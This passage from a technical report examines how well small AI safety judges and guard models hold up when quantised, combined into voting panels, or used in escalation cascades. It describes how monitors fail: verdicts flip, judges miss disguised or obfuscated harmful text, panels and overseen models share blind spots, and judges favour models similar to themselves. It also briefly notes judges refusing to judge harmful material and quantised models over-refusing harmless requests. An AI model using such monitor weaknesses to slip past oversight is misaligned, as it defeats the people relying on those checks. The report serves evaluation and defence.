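### Judges that choose a word

Most safety judges are not reward models. They return a word such as "unsafe", and the margin is the difference between the scores of the possible words. Shewale and colleagues tested three general models of this kind on the same pairs, with "A" and "B" as the verdicts. These are their results in per cent:

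| Judge | Accuracy at 16 bits | Flips, NF4 | Predicted | Flips, round-to-nearest | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.4 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 37.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 8.0 | 13.3 |

The formula is no longer conservative here, as it predicted too few flips in two of the six cases. For Qwen2.5 3B under round-to-nearest, it missed more than a third of the flips. The judges in these two cases sometimes flipped verdicts with margins of three to five noise units, which should almost never happen if the noise follows a bell curve. Some rounding errors must therefore be much larger than the formula allows for.

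As with reward models, accuracy was a poor guide to how many verdicts changed. Round-to-nearest quantisation changed 190 of Qwen2.5 7B's verdicts, while its accuracy rose by only 0.07 points.

The 3B judge's figure of 37.6% comes from a judge that was already poor before quantisation. At 16 bits it was right 67% of the time on a test where guessing scores 50%, and about 90% of its verdicts were within two noise units of a tie. The figures for the 7B judges are more relevant to the models people would use, and they are several times higher than those for the 8B reward model. Training and model generation could explain that difference, but size can't. A guard model probably falls between the two, because it chooses between words as the judges do but has learned from thousands of labelled cases, which should give it wider margins.

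Quantisation can flip even a confident verdict. When a judge chooses between two words, 90% confidence in one of them corresponds to a margin of about 2.2. The noise scale for Qwen2.5 7B under NF4 was 2.15, about the same as that margin, so the formula gives the verdict a 15% chance of flipping. At 99% confidence, the chance is about 2%.

### Unfamiliar cases and persuasive answers

Quantisation may do more damage on cases unlike those a judge was trained on. In Khan and Tiwari's tests, 4-bit quantisation changed 4.3% of the model's decisions on familiar kinds of text and 21.4% on questions from public benchmarks. The second figure is harder to interpret because the model was close to guessing on those questions even before quantisation. Still, a company that tests only on cases like the judge's training data could badly underestimate how many decisions quantisation changes, especially if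 it is about to introduce a new policy.

Shewale and colleagues also gave their reward models 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong but persuasive ones that Qwen2.5 7B had written. At 16 bits, the 0.6B model ranked a wrong solution first 5.9% of the time. Round-to-nearest quantisation raised this to 10.5%. The 8B model's rate barely changed, from 4.4% to 4.6%.

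The direction of the effect was hard to predict. NF4 made one developer's models easier to fool on the whole and another's harder. It also made the general judge Qwen2.5 7B easier to fool and Mistral 7B harder.

The effect disappeared when a stronger 32B model wrote the wrong solutions. These were persuasive enough to mislead the 16-bit models too, so quantisation caused few additional errors. If this carries over to safety, a small judge checking a much stronger model will make more errors because of its limited ability than because of quantisation.

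### Finding the flips in advance

The size of the margin predicts very well which verdicts will flip. In Shewale and colleagues' RewardBench results, a flipped decision had a smaller margin than an unflipped one in about 93% of comparisons. The formula ranks verdicts in the same order as the margin alone, because it divides every margin by the same $\sigma$.

The formula is also a poor way to predict the overall flip rate when the rate can be measured directly. Counting flips on 200 sample problems predicted the rate on other problems from the same benchmark to within 1.0 points on average, while the formula was off by 2.4. When the new problems came from a different dataset, the formula did better because it accounts for how close the new cases are. It was off by 0.6 to 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 for a flip rate carried over from the old data.

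The researchers then tried sending close calls to a larger model. A 0.6B reward model, quantised by round-to-nearest, scored 32 candidate answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. An 8B model at 16 bits re-scored only the candidates that came close to the leader:

| Method | Comparisons re-scored | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised 0.6B model alone | 0% | 80.0% |
| Close calls re-scored by the same 0.6B model at 16 bits | 25% | 80.8% |
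| Close calls re-scored by the 8B model | 25% | 81.5% |
| 8B model alone | 100% | 81.8% |

Re-scoring a quarter of the comparisons recovered 84% of the gap between the two models, with an estimated 52% less computation than using the 8B model throughout, but the gap was under two points. A simpler rule, re-scoring the candidates the small model rated highest, did slightly better with the same amount of computation. The experiment is good evidence that rounding does its damage in close comparisons, but weaker evidence for using the margin to decide which comparisons to pass to the 8B model.

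### A large model at 4 bits or a small one at 16

Quantisation lets a larger judge fit into the same memory. With eight bits to a byte, a 32B model at 4 bits and an 8B model at 16 bits need the same space for their parameters:

$$32 \times 10^9 \times \frac{4}{8} = 8 \times 10^9 \times \frac{16}{8} = 16 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} = 16 \text{ GB}$$

The scales for each group of parameters take extra memory, typically bringing the total to 4.5 bits per parameter. At that size the 32B model needs 18 GB, so it may not fit on hardware that only just holds the 8B model.

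*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off with 63 versions of Llama 3 models from 1B to 70B, and with Qwen3 and an older family for comparison. It plotted each version's performance against its total number of bits. For a given total, a larger model at 4 bits was consistently more accurate than a smaller one at 16 bits. Below 4 bits this reversed, because the rounding errors became too large for the extra parameters to make up for. The 32B model should therefore be the more accurate choice, although this is inferred from trends across many models, not from a direct comparison of these two.

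The answer is less clear if the judge also has to know when it is likely to be wrong. Ayadi and colleagues measured how well each model's uncertainty separated its right answers from its wrong ones, where 50% is no better than chance. These are the results for the 16-bit models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Llama model | Correct answers | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
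| 1B | 34% | 68% |
| 3B | 55% | 72% |
| 8B | 69% | 72% |
| 70B | 73% | 50% |

The 70B model answered the most questions correctly, but its uncertainty did not predict which answers were wrong. Uncertainty predicted errors best in medium-sized models quantised to 4 bits. This matters for any design that uses a judge's confidence to pick out doubtful cases. But these models wrote short answers to factual questions, and uncertainty may behave differently when a model chooses between "safe" and "unsafe".

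At 16 bits, a Qwen2.5 model trained as a judge also did better at the larger size, scoring 85.2% on RewardBench's safety pairs at 7B and 91.9% at 32B. Quantisation can't lower accuracy by more than the flip rate, because each flip turns at most one correct verdict into a wrong one. If the 32B judge flipped 6.4% of its verdicts, as the general Qwen2.5 7B judge did under round-to-nearest, and every flip were a new mistake, it would still score 85.5%, slightly above the 7B judge's 16-bit score. In practice many flips correct an earlier mistake, and a larger judge would probably flip less.

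On the same graphics processor, the 4-bit Qwen3 32B generated 150 tokens per second and the 16-bit Qwen3 8B generated 110. The larger model can match the smaller one's speed because generation speed depends heavily on how many bytes the processor has to fetch for each token. The speed of reading a prompt depends more on arithmetic, and the 32B model requires about four times as much of it. A safety judge typically reads a long record and writes one word, so the 8B model may well be faster in that role.

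### Refusals can move in either direction

Much more research covers how quantisation affects a model's refusal of harmful requests than how it affects judging. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format across six models of up to about 7B parameters. In nine combinations, the similarity of the model's answers to reference texts fell by no more than two points or improved, while its refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop in refusals was in Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ.

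Quantisation can affect ability and refusal differently in larger models too. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models with 7–8B parameters. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5 7B lost less than 2% of its score on each of three multiple-choice medical tests but refused 17.8% fewer harmful medical requests. At 8 bits, no model lost more than 1.9% on the multiple-choice tests.

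Quantisation can also increase refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. By contrast, quantisation made Qwen2.5 3B more likely to continue into harmful content when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, raising the rate from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

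Kaya then tested whether these shifts were just noise, in which case any disturbance of the same size should have a similar effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the parameters, or replacing them with random numbers, produced shifts in both directions that averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every original rounding error gave estimated shifts in the opposite direction, and doubling the errors roughly doubled the shifts. So the direction depends on the exact pattern of errors in a particular copy. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format that rounds differently, shifted neither model.

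This may explain why studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 points less under GPTQ, while Kaya found that it complied with harmful prompts 5 points less. They also used different prompts, with Kadadekar testing plain requests and Kaya testing jailbreaks.

Some of the reported changes come from the way researchers count refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2B parameters. A search for refusal phrases suggested that refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. After correction with human labels, the fall was 3.6 points, and harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points, since an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. Errors of this size can't explain a drop of 68 points, but they could explain some of the smaller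 drops.

### Why judging may be less affected

A model can recognise that a request is dangerous and comply anyway, so fewer refusals after quantisation don't necessarily mean that the model recognises danger less well. Measurements inside models suggest that quantisation leaves recognition fairly intact. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), the gap between harmful and harmless content in Llama 3.1 8B's internal values was 5.67 standard deviations at 16 bits and 5.42 at 4 bits. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reports that quantisation mainly strengthened the tendency to comply and had less effect on safety signals, though recognition weakened in a 1.7B Qwen model at 4 bits.

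The effect of quantisation also depends on the form of the output. A refusal depends largely on the first few tokens, and a small change there can alter the rest of the answer. In Kaya's tests, even 8-bit copies, which are very close to the originals, reproduced only 7–35% of answers word for word, and 3–10% of the answers changed between harmful and harmless. The overall rates stayed about the same because the changes cancelled out. Quantisation may affect a judge that reasons before its verdict more than one that returns a single word, because an early difference can change the reasoning that follows.

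Quantisation could still harm a judge in two ways. Some models refuse to judge harmful material, so a quantised copy that refuses more readily could have lower coverage on the cases that matter most. Rounding errors could also push a judge consistently towards one verdict, as they did with refusals, and the flip formula assumes no such bias. Suppose rounding adds a constant shift of half a noise unit towards "safe". An "unsafe" verdict with a margin of one unit would then have a 31% chance of flipping instead of 16%, while a "safe" verdict with the same margin would have a 7% chance, so the judge would miss more harmful material and raise fewer false alarms.

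### Tests of quantised safety judges

Very few studies have directly tested how quantisation changes a judge's verdicts. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) describes a guard model that Meta compressed to run on small devices and compared with its ordinary 1B and 8B guards. Meta compressed it before and during safety training, so it could adapt to having its weights rounded. Most users instead round the weights of a finished model, which then cannot adapt. Meta's model is also far smaller than most companies would consider for a general judge.

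Other researchers have used 4-bit judges without comparing them with the originals. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) had a 4-bit Qwen2.5 7B choose between a good answer and a deliberately damaged copy. The judge was right 82% of the time in English and 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, it gave the same verdict only 48% of the time when the answers swapped places. Without results for the 16-bit model, we can't tell how much of this weakness comes from quantisation. The test also used only ten original answers per language.

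Kaya's study of refusals used a larger model, a 4-bit Qwen2.5 14B, as its main judge. The judge flagged 21% of Qwen2.5 3B's answers to prompts with a compliant opening as harmful, while Kaya labelled 38% as harmful. Its flags were usually correct, so these figures imply that it missed about half of the harmful answers. The length limit had cut off many of the missed answers just as they began to comply. Kaya counted such answers as harmful and the judge often did not, but this is a difference in what counts as harmful, and a 16-bit judge might have differed from Kaya in the same way.

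There seems to be no published test that compares the same safety judge at 16 and 4 bits for any model between 14B and 70B, or for a current guard model of any size. The trend in reward models suggests that verdicts would rarely flip at these sizes. But that trend covers only models up to 8B, and the general judges in the same study flipped far more often than reward models of similar size.

Some compressed copies are broken. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one method made Gemma 7B give invalid output on 99.8% of prompts, while two 4-bit methods barely changed its share of safe answers. Using 8 bits is usually safer, but a standard 8-bit setting changed 30% of decisions in Khan and Tiwari's model. This was almost entirely because of one type of layer, and keeping layers of that type at full precision cut the figure to 2.9%.

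One common 8-bit method can also make a judge's verdicts less repeatable. Software often processes several cases together in a batch. Abbas and colleagues found that, with this method, rearranging the batches changed 0.57 to 1.19 times as many of a model's answers as the quantisation itself had. A judge with this problem could pass an answer in one batch and flag it in another, even at temperature 0. NF4 did not have this problem.

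A company can check its own quantised copy by running it and the original on the same cases, including some under unfamiliar policies, and comparing coverage and verdicts. People then need to label only the cases where the verdicts differ, because the others can't change the comparison. If 20 of 1,000 verdicts flip, 20 labels are enough to show whether the copy made more mistakes than the original on that sample.

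## Combining small judges and passing hard cases to a larger one

Small judges are cheap enough that a company can run several on every answer and combine their verdicts by vote. It can also run one and send only the answers with low-confidence verdicts to a larger judge. Voting helps to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, and escalation helps only if the small judge's confidence tends to be lower when its verdict is wrong.

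### What voting does to errors

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Voting raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6%, which almost halves the errors. But if all three judges err on the same cases, the company pays for three judges and still gets only 80% accuracy.

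Most panels fall somewhere in between. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe this with a model in which some cases are harder than others. If each judge has a chance $q$ of being right on a particular case, a majority of three is right with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. The more $q$ varies from case to case, the more the judges' errors coincide, which the correlation $\rho$ measures. For three judges who are right 80% of the time on average, the model gives these results:

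| Correlation of errors, $\rho$ | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.6% |
| 0.95 | 80.0% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes almost half of the gain.

For a safety judge, the voting rule matters as well. Three independent judges with a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 10% would do as follows:

| Flag the answer if | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
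| One judge, working alone, flags it | 30% | 10% |
| Any of the three flags it | 2.7% | 27.1% |
| At least two flag it | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three flag it | 65.7% | 0.1% |

If 1% of outputs are unsafe, majority voting would raise the share of flags that are correct from 7% to 22%. But voting increases misses on harms that each judge usually overlooks. If three independent judges each miss 60% of such harms, their majority vote would miss 64.8%.

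### Asking the same judge again

The cheapest panel is one model that judges each case several times. Yang and colleagues tested this as part of a wider study of how replacing the judge affects the scores given to the same answers. They compared Qwen3 judges at 1.7B, 4B, 14B and 32B with four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, and used two other models for reference. None of the four tasks is about safety. In three, judges picked the better of two answers, and in the fourth they graded technical answers on three levels.

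| Task | Cases | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (misleading pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Judge's Verdict (grades) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% |

Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases were significant after correction for multiple tests. Both compared the 1.7B and 4B judges, one on LLMBar and the other on Chatbot Arena. The step from 1.7B to 4B accounts for 15 of the 21 points between the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges on LLMBar. This fits the earlier RewardBench results, where gains also started to flatten at around 4B.

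Repeated votes from the same judge barely helped. On LLMBar, the errors of a Qwen3 judge sampled several times had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, even at a temperature of 0.7, so each new vote mostly repeated the last. Qwen3 1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Going from one vote to five added only eight correct verdicts out of 419, which could easily be chance. Independent votes would have lowered the score, because the judge was right less than half the time. MiniMax's errors were less correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71, but still far from independent.

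Debate produced a much larger gain when a weak judge was paired with a much stronger one, and the simplest explanation is that the weaker judge adopted the stronger one's verdicts. The two judges saw each other's arguments for up to three rounds. Pairing Qwen3 4B with GLM-5.1 raised accuracy by 24 points over the first round, to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of two strong judges, gained only 0.5 to 5 points.

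Even these gains are uncertain. When the software couldn't read a verdict, it recorded "A" in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. Yang and colleagues did not save the raw outputs, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from debate and how much from the software reading more verdicts correctly.

### Different models with similar mistakes

Using different models ought to help more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair of sentences. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

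$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while a panel of independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, the small open Qwen3 32B, scored 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On RewardBench, the panel scored 92.7% and its best member 95.5%. A panel can still protect a company from choosing a poor judge when it doesn't know in advance which will be best. But labelling a few hundred cases and using them to pick the best judge may be the better use of its money.

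Ambiguous sentences can't explain most of the correlation, though some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of them. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.39 between models from different companies and 0.44 between models from the same company, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies.

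*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency on a larger scale. Among 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers.

A judge can also share mistakes with the model it judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity for this called CAPA. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracy:

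$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each picks according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. If two unrelated models are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer another 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.653. If two models with that accuracy agree on 85% of questions, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.57. Unrelated models would score 0, and identical models that are certain of every answer would score 1.

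Goel and colleagues used nine open judges with 7B to 72B parameters, almost exactly this report's range for small models. The judges marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

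Models similar to the judge might have scored higher because they were more accurate, so the researchers also controlled for accuracy. The correlation then fell to 0.60 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.42 for 72B, and to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.45 for 70B. It was 0.65 for Gemma 2 at both 9B and 27B. Small judges therefore seem more prone to this bias in two of the three families.

The researchers then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike. They don't know why, and harder questions explained only a little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If the trend continues, panels of newer judges will provide fewer independent votes, and judges will share more blind spots with the models they check. These findings concern questions with a correct answer, and nobody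 has shown that similarity has the same effect on safety verdicts. It would still be sensible to avoid a judge from the judged model's own family.

### Panels of small safety judges

Researchers already use such panels to label safety data. *Safety Direction Adapter*, a November 2026 paper on repairing the safety of fine-tuned models, takes the majority verdict of Qwen3.5 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, so the two smaller models can outvote the largest.

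Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroGuard*, tested panels of this kind more thoroughly. They took six open models with 4B to 9B parameters from different families and formed all 20 possible panels of three. Each panel judged five models' answers to 5,000 prompts by majority vote. For comparison, the researchers used three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and Llama Guard 3 8B alone. In this table, "mixed" is the median of the 20 panels, and each cell gives the share of harmful answers caught, then the false alarm rate:

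| Judged model | Mixed | Three Llamas | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | 44% / 3.5% | 50% / 5.4% | 32% / 6.8% |
| GLM-4 32B | 41% / 4.7% | 51% / 6.4% | 27% / 6.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22% / 2.9% | 31% / 3.2% | 23% / 7.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 50% / 10.8% | 38% / 4.8% | 36% / 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 68% / 12.9% | 37% / 4.8% | 13% / 0.6% |

The typical mixed panel raised fewer false alarms than the three Llamas on the first three models, but also caught less harm. On the two Qwen models, it caught more harm and raised more false alarms. So mixing the judges mostly changed how readily the panel flagged answers, and did not clearly help it tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Three copies of one model are probably little better than one, because repeated votes correlate strongly.

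Mixing different models helped in some cases. In one, Phi-4 wrote a story in which girls humiliate a boy until he cries and begs. All three copies of Llama passed it, but in the mixed panel, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 flagged it and outvoted Llama.

The typical mixed panel still missed between 32% and 78% of harmful answers, so Chen and colleagues describe it as a way to sort answers by risk, not as a complete safeguard. The share of harmful answers rose steadily with the number of votes, most sharply between one vote and two. The researchers suggest logging answers with one vote, sending those with two to a stronger reviewer, and acting most strictly on those with three.

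The labels in this study came from Qwen3 235B, which may favour Qwen judges. A check of 100 labels appears in one figure as "human validation", but according to the text another AI model did the checking. The original labels marked only nine of those 100 answers as harmful, so the 99% agreement is weak evidence of how accurate the labels are on harmful answers. The software also counted unreadable verdicts as safe, which may have increased the number of harmful answers missed.

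Safety judges can disagree far more than the judges in Kohli's study. In *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), seven safety judges, including two versions of Llama Guard, had a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.23. Voting can change the result more often when judges disagree this much, but the disagreement doesn't show that their errors are independent, since some may use a different definition of harm. Voting does seem to reduce sensitivity to style, as the best panel in *Safer or Luckier?* was less affected by apologies and answer order than most single judges were.

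### Passing uncertain cases to a larger judge

In an escalation system, also called a cascade, the small judge reads every case and returns a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$, the verdict stands. Otherwise a larger judge decides. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to choose the threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a rate the user sets:

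$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable error rate. The method needs a set of human-labelled cases, and Jung and colleagues mostly used 500. It starts with a very high threshold, counts the judge's errors on the labelled cases above that threshold, and computes an upper confidence limit for the true error rate. It then repeats this at progressively lower thresholds and stops before the limit exceeds $\alpha$.

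For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 10% and the judge makes 12 errors on the 200 cases above the current threshold. The measured error rate is 6% and the upper limit, at 90% confidence, is about 9%, so the threshold can go lower. At the next step there are 24 errors in 300 cases. The measured rate is 8%, but the upper limit is just over 10%, so the method keeps the earlier threshold. Using the measured rate alone would often set the threshold too low. When Jung and colleagues tried this, GPT-4 met the target in only about half of their trials. The full method met it in about 91%, in line with its 90% guarantee.

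They tested it on people's preferences between chatbot answers, with a target of 80% agreement:

| Judges, in order of use | Agreement | Cases judged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 0.22 |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 0.13 |

The trade-off still applies, though the models are old. The cascades did better than GPT-4 partly because they left 22–32% of cases undecided. People would have to judge those, and their time could easily cost more than the cascades save. The cost column also covers only OpenAI's fees, not the cost of running the open models.

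Small judges' confidence can be a poor indicator of whether their verdicts are right. On one dataset, Mistral 7B's probabilities were higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones in only 46% of comparisons, slightly worse than chance. Jung and colleagues raised this to 63% by prompting the model five times, each time with different examples of people's preferences, and averaging the results. In another test, using five prompts instead of one raised the cascade's cost more than fourfold but left slightly fewer cases undecided.

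The guarantee limits errors among all accepted verdicts but not the share of unsafe cases the judge misses, which is a serious gap for safety work. When harm is rare, a judge that confidently passes everything meets a 90% target while catching nothing. A company therefore needs a separate limit on misses, measured on labelled unsafe cases. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. It still held when Jung and colleagues switched to answers from models outside the labelled set, but they did not test it against an attacker or with a new policy.

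### The cost of escalation and the errors it leaves

If the small judge costs $c_S$ per case, the larger one $c_L$, and a share $e$ of cases goes to the larger judge, the average cost per case is

$$c_S + e\,c_L.$$

Imagine 10,000 outputs, 100 of them unsafe, with judging fees of $0.10 per thousand for the small judge and $10 for the larger one. The small judge sorts them like this:

| Small judge's decision | Unsafe | Safe |
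|---|---|---|
| Confidently flags | 55 | 100 |
| Confidently passes | 10 | 7,835 |
| Escalates | 35 | 1,965 |

The small judge escalates 2,000 cases, so the total cost is $1 + $20 = $21, compared with $100 for using the larger judge on every case. If the larger judge catches 30 of the 35 unsafe cases it receives, the system misses 15 of the 100 in total. Even with a perfect larger judge, the system would miss the 10 unsafe cases that the small judge confidently passed, because those cases are never escalated.

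Recent tests show similar savings, though the amount varies a lot. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paired Jev, a hosted model that returns only probabilities, with OpenAI's GPT-6 as the larger judge. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the cascade escalated 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of the fee. The fee fell by less than the number of calls, probably because GPT-6 uses more tokens on harder cases. On two new, harder sets of questions, the cascade matched GPT-6 but escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the fee. None of the other cheap or open models that Li and colleagues tried as the first judge stayed within two points of GPT-6 on both main benchmarks while saving at least 30% on each.

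For safety, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) combines a 147-million-parameter guard with the 8B YuFeng-XGuard. On a multilingual test, escalating 43% of requests to the larger model gave an F1 of 77.4, and escalating 62% raised it to 81.1.

Confident errors are most likely where they do the most harm. In Li and colleagues' tests, when Jev was at least 90% confident, its verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time if the better answer was also the more elaborately written one, but 7.9% of the time if the worse answer was more elaborate. Deliberate disguise has a stronger effect. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a simple first-stage classifier that was so confidently wrong about obfuscated text that it escalated only a few per cent of it. Widening the range that counted as uncertain caught far more, but required escalating over half of these cases.

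Sending the confident errors to a larger judge might not fix them either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev and of Decider, an open 27B judge, on tasks such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. Three other language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86% and 48%. Most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the human raters had disagreed, so some may not be real errors. But even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no cascade with these models as the larger judge beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points. The main benefit of the cascades was saving money, since in most tests they could match the best language model for less than half its cost.

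A company can look for confident misses by having people check a random sample of the answers its small judge passed, but this takes many labels when harm is rare. In the example above, only 10 of the 7,845 confidently passed answers are unsafe, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 12% chance of including any of them. Adding known unsafe answers to the traffic, including disguised ones, would show much sooner whether the small judge escalates them.
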